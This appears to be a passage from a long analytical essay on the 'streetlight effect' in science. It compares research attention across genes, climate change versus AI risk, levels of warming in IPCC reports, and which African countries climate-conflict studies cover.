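The test is imperfect because the database covers only part of what scientists learn. It doesn't record a protein's role in disease, and half of its experimental entries appeared at least four years after the paper they came from. There may also be no suitable terms left to describe a well-known protein. Research on a popular protein might therefore lead to a better treatment without raising the protein's score.

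Counts of papers can also exaggerate how much research a gene receives. Insulin appears in thousands of papers because doctors measure it in patients, even if the research is not about how it works. Phan and colleagues excluded 111 proteins for reasons like this but could not remove every such protein. Some papers may not contain real research. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* warns about paper mills, which sell manuscripts to scientists. Research may be spread more evenly across genes than the number of papers suggests.

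### A shared preference, but not a slight one

Genetics most strongly supports the second of the three parts of the claim about research communities, that researchers share a preference. NIH grants for exploratory research, innovative research and training all show the same imbalance as the wider literature. Researchers who work on other species also neglect the counterparts of little-studied human genes. COVID-19 had no research tradition of its own, yet *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists were ignoring genes identified by genome-wide studies unless those genes were already popular. That analysis came early in the pandemic, before anyone knew how important each gene was or had much time to follow them up. Still, scientists with independent tastes would be unlikely to neglect the same genes in so many settings.

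The evidence for tractability bias is weaker. Stoeger and Amaral found that new genes have been under-represented since the late 1990s, even after allowing for several signs of a gene's importance. This shows that scientists prefer familiar genes, and cases like C1orf106 suggest that the preference sometimes goes too far. But nobody can say how much of the preference is justified without knowing what work on neglected genes would have produced.

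Early advantages clearly last, and the nuclear receptors show how tools and papers can reinforce each other. But inequality among genes has hardly changed since 2000, and the lead of the 50 favourite kinases has slowly shrunk. This fits reinforcement a little below 1 in the two-field model, where a large initial lead shrinks slowly, better than it fits a small lead growing out of control. The initial differences were also large, because many genes were very hard to find or study with 1980s methods. Genetics is therefore good evidence that a large difference in accessibility can shape research long after the technical obstacles have eased, but it doesn't show that a slight preference can create such a difference.

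## Does the streetlight effect explain why climate change got attention before AI risk?

Researchers choose between fields in much the same way as they choose between genes to study. Scientists publish tens of thousands of papers a year on climate change, but until recently almost nobody studied how people might lose control of an AI system more capable than themselves. One explanation is that climate change is easier to study. A chemist can measure the carbon dioxide in a flask of air, whereas for most of the history of AI no system was capable enough to be worth testing for dangerous behaviour. This explanation fits the decades in which scientists neglected both problems, but it explains less well when each problem got attention. A sensible planner would also have put climate change first for much of that time.

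### Two long waits

The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote published the link between carbon dioxide and temperature in 1856, according to Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos*. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius argued that industrial emissions might one day warm the planet, but other scientists dismissed his idea as faulty (American Institute of Physics, *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect*). The historian Spencer Weart judged in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) that scientists then learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century.

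G. S. Callendar, an English engineer and amateur climate researcher, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was accumulating and already raising temperatures. Most scientists found this implausible. They thought that if the warming did continue, it would be a good thing, according to Scientific American's excerpt from *The Discovery of Global Warming*. In the 1950s, his claims prompted a few of them to look again with better techniques, funded by military agencies that wanted to understand the weather and the seas.

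Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958 and within a few years had shown it was rising. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple computer model to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 2°C. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed later models for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979 and put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990.

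Warnings about AI came from equally eminent people. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people give a machine a purpose and can't interrupt it, they should be sure the purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

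Few researchers followed this up in the next four decades. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, brought the argument to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and several universities and AI companies set up dedicated research groups over the next few years. Even so, the subject remained marginal. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identified no technical research agenda that discussed at length the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

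OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2025 a panel supported by about 30 governments published the first International AI Safety Report. By 2026 about one paper in twelve at the leading machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong.

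| | Climate change | Risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from a prominent scientist | 1896 (Arrhenius) | 1951 (Turing) |
| Researchers get something relevant to measure | 1958 (Keeling's record) | About 2020 (capable language models) |
| First intergovernmental assessment | 1990 | 2025 |
| Years from warning to assessment | 94 | 74 |

By this crude measure, the path from first warning to official assessment was 20 years shorter for AI risk than for climate change, because it started 55 years later and ended 35 years later. The result depends on the choice of milestones, and these two starting points differ in kind, since Arrhenius made a calculation that others could check, while Turing made a prediction in a lecture. But climate change may have received attention first partly because somebody raised the alarm about it first.

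### Counting papers and people

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made an early and much-repeated comparison of this kind. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for a few phrases. His chart shows about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction, according to *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on his work. "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate" also returned more papers than human extinction.

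Bostrom feared that extra money wouldn't fix this, because it might go mostly to relatively minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods. Far more important risks, such as machine superintelligence, would require "a more inconvenient shift in research focus". This is the streetlight argument applied to global risks, although Bostrom also blamed unresolved philosophical problems, people's insensitivity to very large numbers, and the small share of the benefit that any one country gets from preventing a catastrophe.

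Bostrom's comparison is weak because he counted papers that use a particular phrase rather than all the papers on the subject. Someone who models a nuclear winter may never write "human extinction". Bostrom conceded in a note that much academic work deals with individual existential risks. By June 2015 the same database held almost 120,000 research articles on climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *The most cited climate change papers*. The number of papers on dung beetles is also irrelevant. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected that if a topic exists, somebody will make it their life's work. Many papers on one minor topic don't show that the people who wrote them would have had anything useful to say about extinction.

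Newer counts have a similar problem, because no two of them define a field the same way. For climate change, Pesquisa FAPESP's *Scientific articles on climate change* uses a broad count from the Web of Science, a database of journals, while *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* gives a lower figure that the researcher Danial Khojasteh obtained with a customised search. For AI safety, *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a very broad definition, while the LessWrong analysis covers only papers accepted at three conferences.

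| Count | Number of papers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, broad | 41,421 in 2022 | Journal articles on any aspect of climate change |
| Climate change, narrow | More than 14,000 a year | Peer-reviewed climate science |
| AI safety, broad | About 45,000 in 2018–2023 | English-language articles on safety, security and related concerns, selected by a machine-learning model |
| AI safety, narrow | 744 in 2025 | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, selected by a language model from titles and abstracts |

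ETO reports that yearly output in its broad AI safety category grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. If growth was steady, about 13,600 of the 45,000 articles appeared in 2023, and more if growth came late, as ETO suggests. That is about the same as the narrow count for climate change, but the broad climate count is 56 times the narrow AI safety count. Whether climate change gets much more research than AI safety therefore depends on the definitions used.

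A later ETO table, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with an American author in 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. But the broad category probably includes a lot of work that has little to do with losing control of advanced AI, and the narrow one leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of the work on losing control appears. Carbon Brief's climate total of 1.8 million publications is even broader because it includes anything within two citation steps of an IPCC report, going back to a botany book from 1483.

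Growth rates are easier to compare than totals. Articles on climate change increased almost 27-fold between 2001 and 2022, while articles on all subjects increased 2.6-fold, so climate change's share of all articles grew about tenfold in 21 years. AI safety's share of the conference papers grew 25-fold in seven years, from 0.3% to 8.3%. But there were only nine AI safety papers in 2019, and a field that small can grow quickly.

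Counts of people have similar problems. A 2025 tally of AI safety organisations came to about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical work, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. The tally leaves out academics who work on safety outside these organisations. It also lists 10 staff at one Berkeley group, where a researcher said there were about 18. Britain's 690,900 green jobs, which people sometimes compare with the AI safety total, are jobs in industries that help the environment, and most are not in research. A fairer comparison would count only people who study climate change.

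Funding is even harder to compare, because climate budgets pay for satellites and power stations as well as research. The sources of funding clearly differ, though. Governments have paid for much of climate science. Among the conference papers on AI safety, 120 credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, while the next most credited philanthropic funder appears in 10. These credits don't show how much each funder gave, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers.

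### What a streetlight would predict

If ease of study explains which problems got attention, three patterns would follow. Researchers would turn to a problem once they could measure it. Their number would jump when the problem became testable, even if nobody had changed their mind about its importance. And because past work attracts further work, the first researchers would have a lasting influence on what later researchers do.

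Early climate science fits the first prediction. In the mid-20th century it was a minor field, and people who called themselves climatologists mostly compiled weather statistics, according to the American Institute of Physics. Arrhenius's argument had been available all along, but the field changed when scientists got better instruments and computers. They got these largely because of the Cold War, so the timing had little to do with how important anyone thought global warming was. Weart calls this change an accidental meeting of old interests and new techniques.

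But researchers could measure the rise in carbon dioxide for about thirty years before climate change became a fashionable subject. *The growth of climate change science* (Stanhill, 2001) counted 7,000 abstracts in total and found that the number was doubling every 11 years. At that rate, there would have been roughly 500 by 1960, and the literature would not have reached 2,000 until the 1980s. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016) found that the number of climate papers then increased tenfold between 1991 and 2010, doubling every five to six years, and suggests that the IPCC's reports may have been responsible.

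Keeling had to create the record, and then he and others spent years struggling to keep it funded, so he wasn't simply going where measuring was easy. The government programmes that eventually supported the work were disorganised and politically fragile, and the American Institute of Physics credits its survival mainly to the scientists' persistence. The drunk in the joke searches where there is already light, but Keeling created a new source of evidence because a few people already thought the question worth studying.

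The second prediction seems to fit AI better. The LessWrong analysis counted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Researchers submitted some of the 2023 papers before ChatGPT came out and all of the 2024 papers after it. They also had more to test after February 2023, when Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a language model they could run and inspect themselves.

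Beliefs about AI changed at the same time, so this case doesn't fit the prediction that attention would jump without a change in judged importance. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, also cites polls in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

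Looking at people who were worried before ChatGPT partly avoids this difficulty. Staff at dedicated safety organisations already thought AI safety was important, so any jump in their output is less likely to reflect a change of mind. Their output rose from 5 papers in 2019 to 150 in 2026, but they also had more money and colleagues. Most of the growth in safety papers came from elsewhere. About a third of the safety papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 16% in 2026. The counts don't show whether the newcomers came because they could finally run experiments, because they had become worried, or because safety had become a good topic for a paper.

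The streetlight effect explains earlier years less well. From 2020 to 2022, the largest area of safety research was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a system. Researchers could already test this well, yet safety never exceeded 1% of papers in those years. The ability to run experiments was not enough to attract many people to safety research, just as Keeling's measurements had not been enough in climate science.

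The third prediction has the least support. The first organisation devoted to AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrated on mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should behave. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences belong to that area, though much of this work appears elsewhere. In climate research, physicists and modellers came first and their work remained a large part of the field, but by 2010 more papers dealt with plants and other living matter on land than with climate models.

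Early entrants may still have influenced the field in ways that counts of topics don't capture. The IPCC still publishes its assessments in three parts, on the physical science, the impacts and the reduction of emissions. The literature they draw on has grown from 2,315 references in the first cycle to 82,523 in the sixth. A researcher who wants the panel to cite her work has a reason to fit it into one of those parts, though it is hard to say how much this has shifted what people study.

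### Good reasons to look at climate first

Keeling's record made the carbon cycle easier to study, and it was also evidence that Arrhenius and Callendar had been right to worry. The benchmark for the ideal allocation multiplies importance by tractability, so a measurement that raises both should attract many more researchers even if no one is biased.

Suppose scientists think a danger has a 20% chance of being real. Evidence from new instruments then raises their estimate to 80%, and the instruments also make each researcher twice as productive. The problem's expected importance has risen fourfold and its tractability twofold, so its weight has risen eightfold. If few people worked on it before, its share of researchers should rise about eightfold too, and a tenfold rise would be only slightly excessive. But someone who considered the productivity gain and overlooked the new evidence would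 expect a twofold rise, and would conclude that the field was five times as large as it should be.

For most of the 20th century, the evidence that climate change was dangerous improved faster than the evidence that AI was. By 1979, Charney's panel could estimate roughly how much warming to expect, but nobody could make a comparable estimate for dangerous AI, which did not yet exist and which many AI researchers thought was generations away. If those researchers were right, early work on controlling it would probably have been wasted, because nobody could know what kind of system it would be. The neglect of AI risk before about 2010 may therefore have been a reasonable bet.

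That defence is weaker for the years since. Machine-learning researchers who gave a 50% chance of human-level performance by 2060 were describing something their students might live to see, and a serious risk forty years off would deserve more than a few dozen papers. But the fact that the subject deserved more attention doesn't show that researchers ignored it because it was hard to measure.

Embarrassment may have kept some researchers away from AI risk. Science fiction had popularized AI catastrophe long before researchers studied it seriously, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists sensational media coverage as a deterrent for academics. Climate science had no close equivalent, though Callendar's experience suggests that a researcher there could also be isolated and seen as a crank. Any such stigma would have deterred researchers even if AI risk had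 been easy to study, so it is a rival explanation to the streetlight effect.

Existing disciplines also mattered. A meteorologist or oceanographer could take up global warming without changing departments, much as Gautheron's particle physicists could take up dark matter. No department had members who could easily take up the control of superintelligent machines. This explanation overlaps with the streetlight account, since people find it easier to study problems they are already trained for. Bostrom made the same point when he wrote about established disciplines and familiar methods.

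Politics and media are harder to assess because their effects were mixed. Industries with something to lose opposed climate research, which should have held it back, but governments created the IPCC and campaigners publicised its findings. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) found that public and scientific attention were roughly aligned across countries, with awareness of the problem above 90% in much of North America and Europe. That could mean that scientists alarm the public, that a worried public funds research, or simply that rich countries have more public concern and more research.

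### The charge against technologists

Critics of AI safety have used the streetlight argument against it. They argue that people who are good with computers see AI risk as the world's most important problem because it calls for their skills. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this complaint in Vox in 2015, after attending an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters.

AI risk probably appealed to some technologists because it suited their skills. But if that explained technologists' interest in general, machine-learning researchers should have been among the first to take it up, since their skills suited it best. In 2019 they devoted only nine of 2,701 conference papers to it, and a philosopher did more than any of them to popularise the problem. This explanation fits the period after 2023 better, when safety research came to look much like the rest of machine learning and the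 number of papers rose sharply.

Effective altruists face a related accusation over climate change. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the movement, once gave climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness because so many people already worked on it. Its profile focused on warming of 6°C or more, which is unlikely. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in 2015 that the likely economic damage was equal to losing about a year's growth, though he added that a small chance of catastrophic warming might make the expected harm much greater.

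Some members thought this undervalued climate change. They argued that the movement relied on simple models, which work for choosing between malaria nets and deworming tablets but not for assessing a change that affects crops, disease, migration and coral reefs at once. On this view, effective altruists are subject to the streetlight effect themselves, and they overlook climate change because nobody can reliably estimate how much good comes from avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide. Other members complained that the movement preferred abstract, intellectually stimulating problems and found climate change too familiar and depressing.

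These complaints are hard to reconcile. A movement that supported only what it could measure would be unlikely to have championed AI risk in 2014, when there was almost nothing to measure. A movement could be biased towards numbers in one choice and towards interesting puzzles in another, but then neither bias would predict much about which problems will be neglected.

The dispute about neglectedness is more substantial. One critic said that refusing to work on climate change because many others do is like refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has plenty of soldiers. Emissions were still rising, he argued, so the world was plainly not doing enough. But a problem can be crowded and still far from solved, because the harm that remains counts towards its importance, not its neglectedness. The army analogy works where partial success is worth little, as it may be in a war, but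 each tonne cut from carbon dioxide emissions reduces warming a little, whether or not the world reaches its target.

Under the logarithmic benchmark, if climate change had 50 times as many researchers as AI risk, a newcomer would do more good in climate change only if it were more than 50 times as important, after adjusting for tractability. If the two fields were the same size, climate change would have to be only slightly more important. The paper counts are consistent with almost any ratio between these two. The popularity of climate change therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which depends heavily on which climate researchers and which AI researchers one compares.

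People in the movement also disagreed more than the criticism implied. In 2018 Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said that effective altruists probably did neglect climate change, and that warming much worse than expected was more likely than most people realised. Respondents to the movement's 2019 survey ranked climate change second among their top priorities.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

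Uneven attention does harm only if some of it would otherwise have gone somewhere better. An expert on ice cores who had never heard of global warming would have studied something else about ice, not how to control intelligent machines. Most established scientists switch only to topics close to their own, as Gautheron found for physicists, so the growth of climate research probably took few of them away from AI. Students, donors and politicians can choose more freely between the two.

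There is little direct evidence on whether concern about climate change reduces concern about AI, or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from a dispute among people who worry about AI. When extinction from AI became a public topic in 2023, critics such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said it was distracting people from existing harms, including biased algorithms and the concentration of corporate power.

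Later events don't support this. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Google searches for leading critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. In August 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

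In a statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, searches about existential risk had mixed but mostly small effects on searches for other topics. An increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Grants also take months to arrange, so money awarded in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities.

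Still, the pattern is what we would expect if a frightening story about AI makes people more interested in AI generally. Interest in one risk from a technology may raise interest in another risk from the same technology, which would not happen between climate change and AI. A closer parallel might be climate change and air pollution, which both come largely from burning fuel but have different victims and remedies. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people suspect that climate change has drawn attention away from it. But that share has fallen over the past three decades in rich and middle-income countries. It has not fallen in poor countries, and nobody has shown that attention to climate change is the reason.

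As safety papers have increased in machine learning, so have papers on other subjects. The three conferences accepted 2,692 papers on other subjects in 2019 and 10,980 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure covers only two of them. When a field grows this much, every topic can expand at once. If one topic were displacing another, it would be easier to see in a field with a fixed budget.

Some people want concern about one risk to displace concern about another. Bostrom suggested that those who become more worried about existential risk might deliberately worry less about smaller dangers, such as the occasional terrorist attack, so that total fear doesn't increase and give governments an excuse for repression. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* makes a gentler proposal. Because some risks from AI may arrive before many of the effects of climate change, it suggests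 that climate researchers reconsider their balance of short-term and long-term work, their training of graduate students and their links with AI safety researchers, but not that they abandon their field.

### Why two histories are not enough

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of whether the streetlight effect explains why climate change got attention before AI risk. Writers such as Dahlgren have compared the two, usually to point out that both involve points of no return, prophets of doom and solutions that wait on politicians. They are comparing how people talk about the problems and don't try to explain why one became prominent first.

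Keeling measured carbon dioxide for decades before climate research boomed, so being measurable does not quickly make a problem popular. Turing, Wiener and Good warned about AI long before its risks got much attention, so a warning from a famous scientist isn't enough either. But climate change had an earlier warning, better instruments, nearer harms, an existing profession and less of a reputation for science fiction. Any one of these could account for its lead, and two cases are too few to show which of them did, however detailed the histories.

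A better test would follow a dozen or more risks for several decades. Bostrom's 2013 list of important but inconvenient subjects would be a useful start, since it includes molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism and synthetic biology as well as machine superintelligence. Only some of these have become much easier to study since then. If researchers moved only to those subjects while experts' estimates of the dangers stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the streetlight account. The test would need estimates from before the new tools arrived, which would be hard to get, because experts may have changed their estimates as soon as there was something to measure.

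## Within climate research, are the worst outcomes under-studied?

Comparing topics within one field removes several explanations that nobody could separate when comparing climate change with AI risk. A scientist who studies 2°C of warming and one who studies 4°C may apply to the same funders, publish in the same journals and share the broad goal of limiting the harm. Neither topic has a reputation as science fiction. If research still favours one level of warming, the reason is probably something about the topics themselves, such as how easy they are to study or how much governments want to know about them.

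Researchers have compared both levels of warming and countries in this way. Ease of study explains which countries researchers study much better than it explains which temperatures they study.

### Counting degrees

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020. It compared the counts with Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's estimates of how likely each level of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million (ppm), which many emissions scenarios exceed by 2100, warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds probability but accounted for just over 10% of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and less than 1% of mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

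These figures may understate the gap, because many mentions of high temperatures weren't about future global warming. The fifth assessment's report on impacts mentioned 8°C only three times, and one of those was about local warming in the Arctic and another about the best temperature for salmon.

The choice of 700 ppm matters a great deal, though. Jehn and colleagues note that the policies governments had already announced would lead to about 550 ppm. At that concentration, the mentions roughly match the probabilities if one leaves out the special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested. With that report included, they match only at about 450 ppm, not far above the 410 ppm that the atmosphere had already passed.

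Even a perfect match would not be ideal, because hotter outcomes do more harm. Suppose 2°C of warming has an 80% chance and does 1 unit of harm, while 4°C has a 20% chance and does 5 units. The hotter outcome then accounts for 56% of the expected harm. If research on 4°C were half as productive as research on 2°C, it should still get 38% of the effort under the logarithmic benchmark, and giving it only 10% would waste about a quarter of all effort.

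In 2022 Jehn and several co-authors extended the count of temperature mentions to IPCC reports going back to the first assessment. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally. The fifth shifted sharply towards 2°C, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above 2°C. The special report on 1.5°C accounts for little of this shift, since removing it from the count lowers the share of mentions that refer to 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%.

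Word counts are a crude measure of research. A sentence about governments' agreement to stay below 2°C counts as a mention, even if it reports no finding. Jehn and colleagues also searched two databases of academic papers and found a similar pattern, but the searches returned too many false matches to give reliable numbers. The IPCC gave better evidence in the fifth assessment itself, where it said that quantitative estimates of the total impact of warming above 3°C were rare.

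### The dispute over high-emission scenarios

Climate modellers often start from a scenario of future emissions rather than a temperature. The highest standard scenario, RCP8.5, leads to about 4.3°C of warming by 2100. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) counted mentions of scenarios rather than temperatures, and found that RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half in the impact reports of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. Many researchers now consider those emissions implausible, so by this measure the IPCC had paid too much attention to extreme futures.

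Both counts can be right, because someone who runs a crop model under RCP8.5 is studying a very hot world even if her paper never mentions 4°C. Mentions of RCP8.5 also rose somewhat between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the temperatures mentioned shifted lower. The temperature counts therefore don't show that researchers lost interest in hot futures.

The popularity of RCP8.5 may even be a streetlight effect in the opposite direction. A large change in climate is easier to detect in a model than a small one, and results are easy to compare when many teams already use the same scenario. Convenience could have drawn modellers towards an unlikely extreme, though none of these counts tests that explanation.

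The outlook for emissions has improved since RCP8.5 became standard. Burgess and colleagues consider a middle scenario a more plausible upper limit, and the IPCC gives that scenario a very likely warming range of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, an essay from a group critical of climate alarm, claims that most worst-case estimates for 2100 are now 3°C or less. Skeptical Science's *Getting climate risk wrong* accepts that the outlook is better but argues that warming above 4°C is still possible because the climate's response is uncertain. Lower emissions weaken the comparison that Jehn and colleagues made at 700 ppm, but there is still a case for studying 3°C because it is within the expected range.

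*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most ambitious case for studying extremes. It calls for research on whether climate change could cause mass deaths, the collapse of societies or human extinction, and on how one kind of damage sets off another. For example, a cyclone might destroy a region's power lines and leave people without cooling in the heat wave that follows. These questions are not mainly about temperature. Most arise at 2°C as well as at 4°C, so counting scenarios doesn't show how well researchers have covered them.

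Burgess and colleagues also objected that exaggerated fears can do harm. They pointed to forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. They worried too that more work on catastrophe would crowd out research on more likely futures.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues agreed that the highest emissions look unlikely, but argued that lower emissions could produce the same temperatures if the climate responds more strongly. They also divided the risk into five layers, running from emissions to the way societies respond. They calculated that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of a disaster in at least one is about 5%. The 99% is an assumption, and raising it to 99.9% would reduce the result to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough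 for catastrophe. It shows that several small risks can add up, but doesn't establish how much research they deserve.

### Targets, caution or difficulty?

Jehn and colleagues think researchers may be answering the questions policymakers ask. They also suggest that climate scientists, after years of being accused of alarmism, prefer to err on the side of "least drama", and that the IPCC's need for consensus makes its reports more conservative. Kemp and colleagues agree, and add that realistic studies of how risks combine are harder to do.

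Policy demand fits the timing better than research difficulty or the IPCC's consensus procedure does. Governments formally adopted the 2°C goal in 2010 and added the aspiration of 1.5°C in 2015. Mentions of 2°C jumped in the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and mentions of 1.5°C jumped in the sixth. Studying 4°C of warming didn't become harder over those years. The IPCC had always worked by consensus, so its procedure can't easily explain why the first four assessments were balanced and the next two were not.

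Newer evidence also raises doubts about the role of caution. Galiani and colleagues (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research study quoted by The Spectator Australia, used language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with the shorter summaries that its lead authors and governments write for policymakers. The shorter versions leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence, mostly because they emphasised the larger impacts within a reported range and almost never because they chose worst-case emissions scenarios. If a preference for less dramatic claims shaped the whole process, we would expect the summaries to lean the other way. Caution may still affect which studies scientists choose to do, which this comparison can't detect.

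Focusing research on the temperature targets is partly sensible, because the IPCC, in its chapter on Africa, expects severe and widespread damage between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, including lower food production and more deaths. But warming may exceed the targets. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues wrote that no country had policies compatible with 1.5°C. If researchers mostly study the warming levels that governments aim for, they will be poorly prepared for higher ones, and this can happen even if they have no preference for easy problems.

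Difficulty is a better explanation for the shortage of work on how disasters combine. Such a study needs an ecologist, an economist and perhaps a specialist in civil war, and they have no standard scenario for how a harvest failure turns into a banking crisis. However, the evidence that such studies are scarce is mostly the judgement of Kemp and colleagues, who were proposing a research programme to fill the gap.

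### Where climate researchers go

The evidence on countries fits the streetlight joke more closely. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix used Google Scholar to measure how much climate change research dealt with each African country. *The Streetlight Effect in Climate-Conflict Research on Africa* (Hendrix 2017), a summary of this work, reports that larger and more populous countries got more attention, as one would hope. But countries more exposed to climate change, or less able to adapt to it, did not get more attention. Former British colonies and countries with strong civil liberties got more, as did politically stable countries to a lesser extent. Researchers had written more about Kenya and South Africa than about 29 other countries that together cover nearly half the continent.

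Hendrix gives ordinary reasons for this. Researchers prefer places where they can travel safely, speak the language and find colleagues, and Britain kept the most thorough colonial records. Some of these reasons are good, since scientists learn more from each year of work when they have a century of rainfall data, and they shouldn't be expected to risk kidnapping. But the benefits of a study also depend on who needs it. Hendrix notes that the IPCC recommends community-level adaptation where governments are weak, yet 75% of the evidence for that advice comes from former British colonies, so the advice may not apply in Burundi or the Central African Republic.

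The problems researchers want to study may cause the shortage of data. Schultz and Mankin (2018) examine how the risk of civil conflict affects temperature records in sub-Saharan Africa. If fighting closes weather stations, the countries where climate and violence might interact most will also be the hardest to study.

### Looking for climate wars

Researchers studying whether climate change causes violence may choose countries where they already know there is violence. Many have studied whether drought helped start Syria's civil war in 2011, but few have studied Jordan or Lebanon, which had the same drought and no war. Studying only Syria can show how drought might contribute to a war, but not how often droughts occur without one.

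For *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (2018), Adams, Ide and colleagues searched a database for articles published between 1990 and April 2017. They narrowed 5,938 results to 124 that dealt with climate change and violent conflict in a named place, then used data on 183 countries to see what predicted whether a country was mentioned. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 appeared almost three times as often as others. Exposure to climate change made no significant difference. Of the 20 places at the top of two rankings of climate exposure and risk, the articles never discussed 11, including Haiti, the Philippines and Yemen.

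Former British colonies again received more attention, even after Adams and colleagues dropped Kenya and Sudan, the two most studied countries. This may be partly because the database mainly covers journals in English, so research on Mali or Chad published in French would be less likely to appear in it.

In *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019) repeated the test with Google Scholar searches of the field's leading journals. They confirmed the streetlight effect but disagreed with the original study about exposure.

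| Does a country get more attention if it… | Hendrix (all climate research, Africa) | Adams and colleagues (climate and conflict) | Hendrix and Poinsatte (climate and conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more exposed to climate change? | No | No | Yes |
| has had more armed conflict? | Not reported | Yes | Yes, but the evidence is weaker |
| is a former British colony? | Yes | Yes | Yes, more strongly |

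Hendrix and Poinsatte also found that countries with more UNESCO World Heritage Sites and more books about them in the Library of Congress received more attention. This suggests that some countries interest scholars and the wider world more, which is different from being easy to study. But earlier research on a country also makes it easier for the next person to study.

The result on armed conflict led to an argument about how biased selection affects the findings. Adams and colleagues thought it made the link between climate and conflict look stronger than it is. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that the selection was biased but replied that it need not exaggerate the link, because a more representative set of countries might reveal a stronger one. He noted that one study Adams and colleagues cited as an example looked at Mali, where a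 link seemed especially likely, and found none. Solomon Hsiang, who led an influential review of the evidence, complained in a comment quoted in Political Violence at Glance's *The Sophomore Curse* that Adams and colleagues had not shown how the bias could affect the field's findings.

Levy is right about what the existing studies prove, but that doesn't affect the complaint about research priorities, which is that nobody knows much about the places researchers skip. Tanzania had 61 battle deaths between 1989 and 2015, and Somalia had almost 700 times as many, yet Hendrix found that the two countries got nearly equal attention in Journal of Peace Research articles. A preference for safe countries with good records would explain that pattern much better than demand from governments worried about security.

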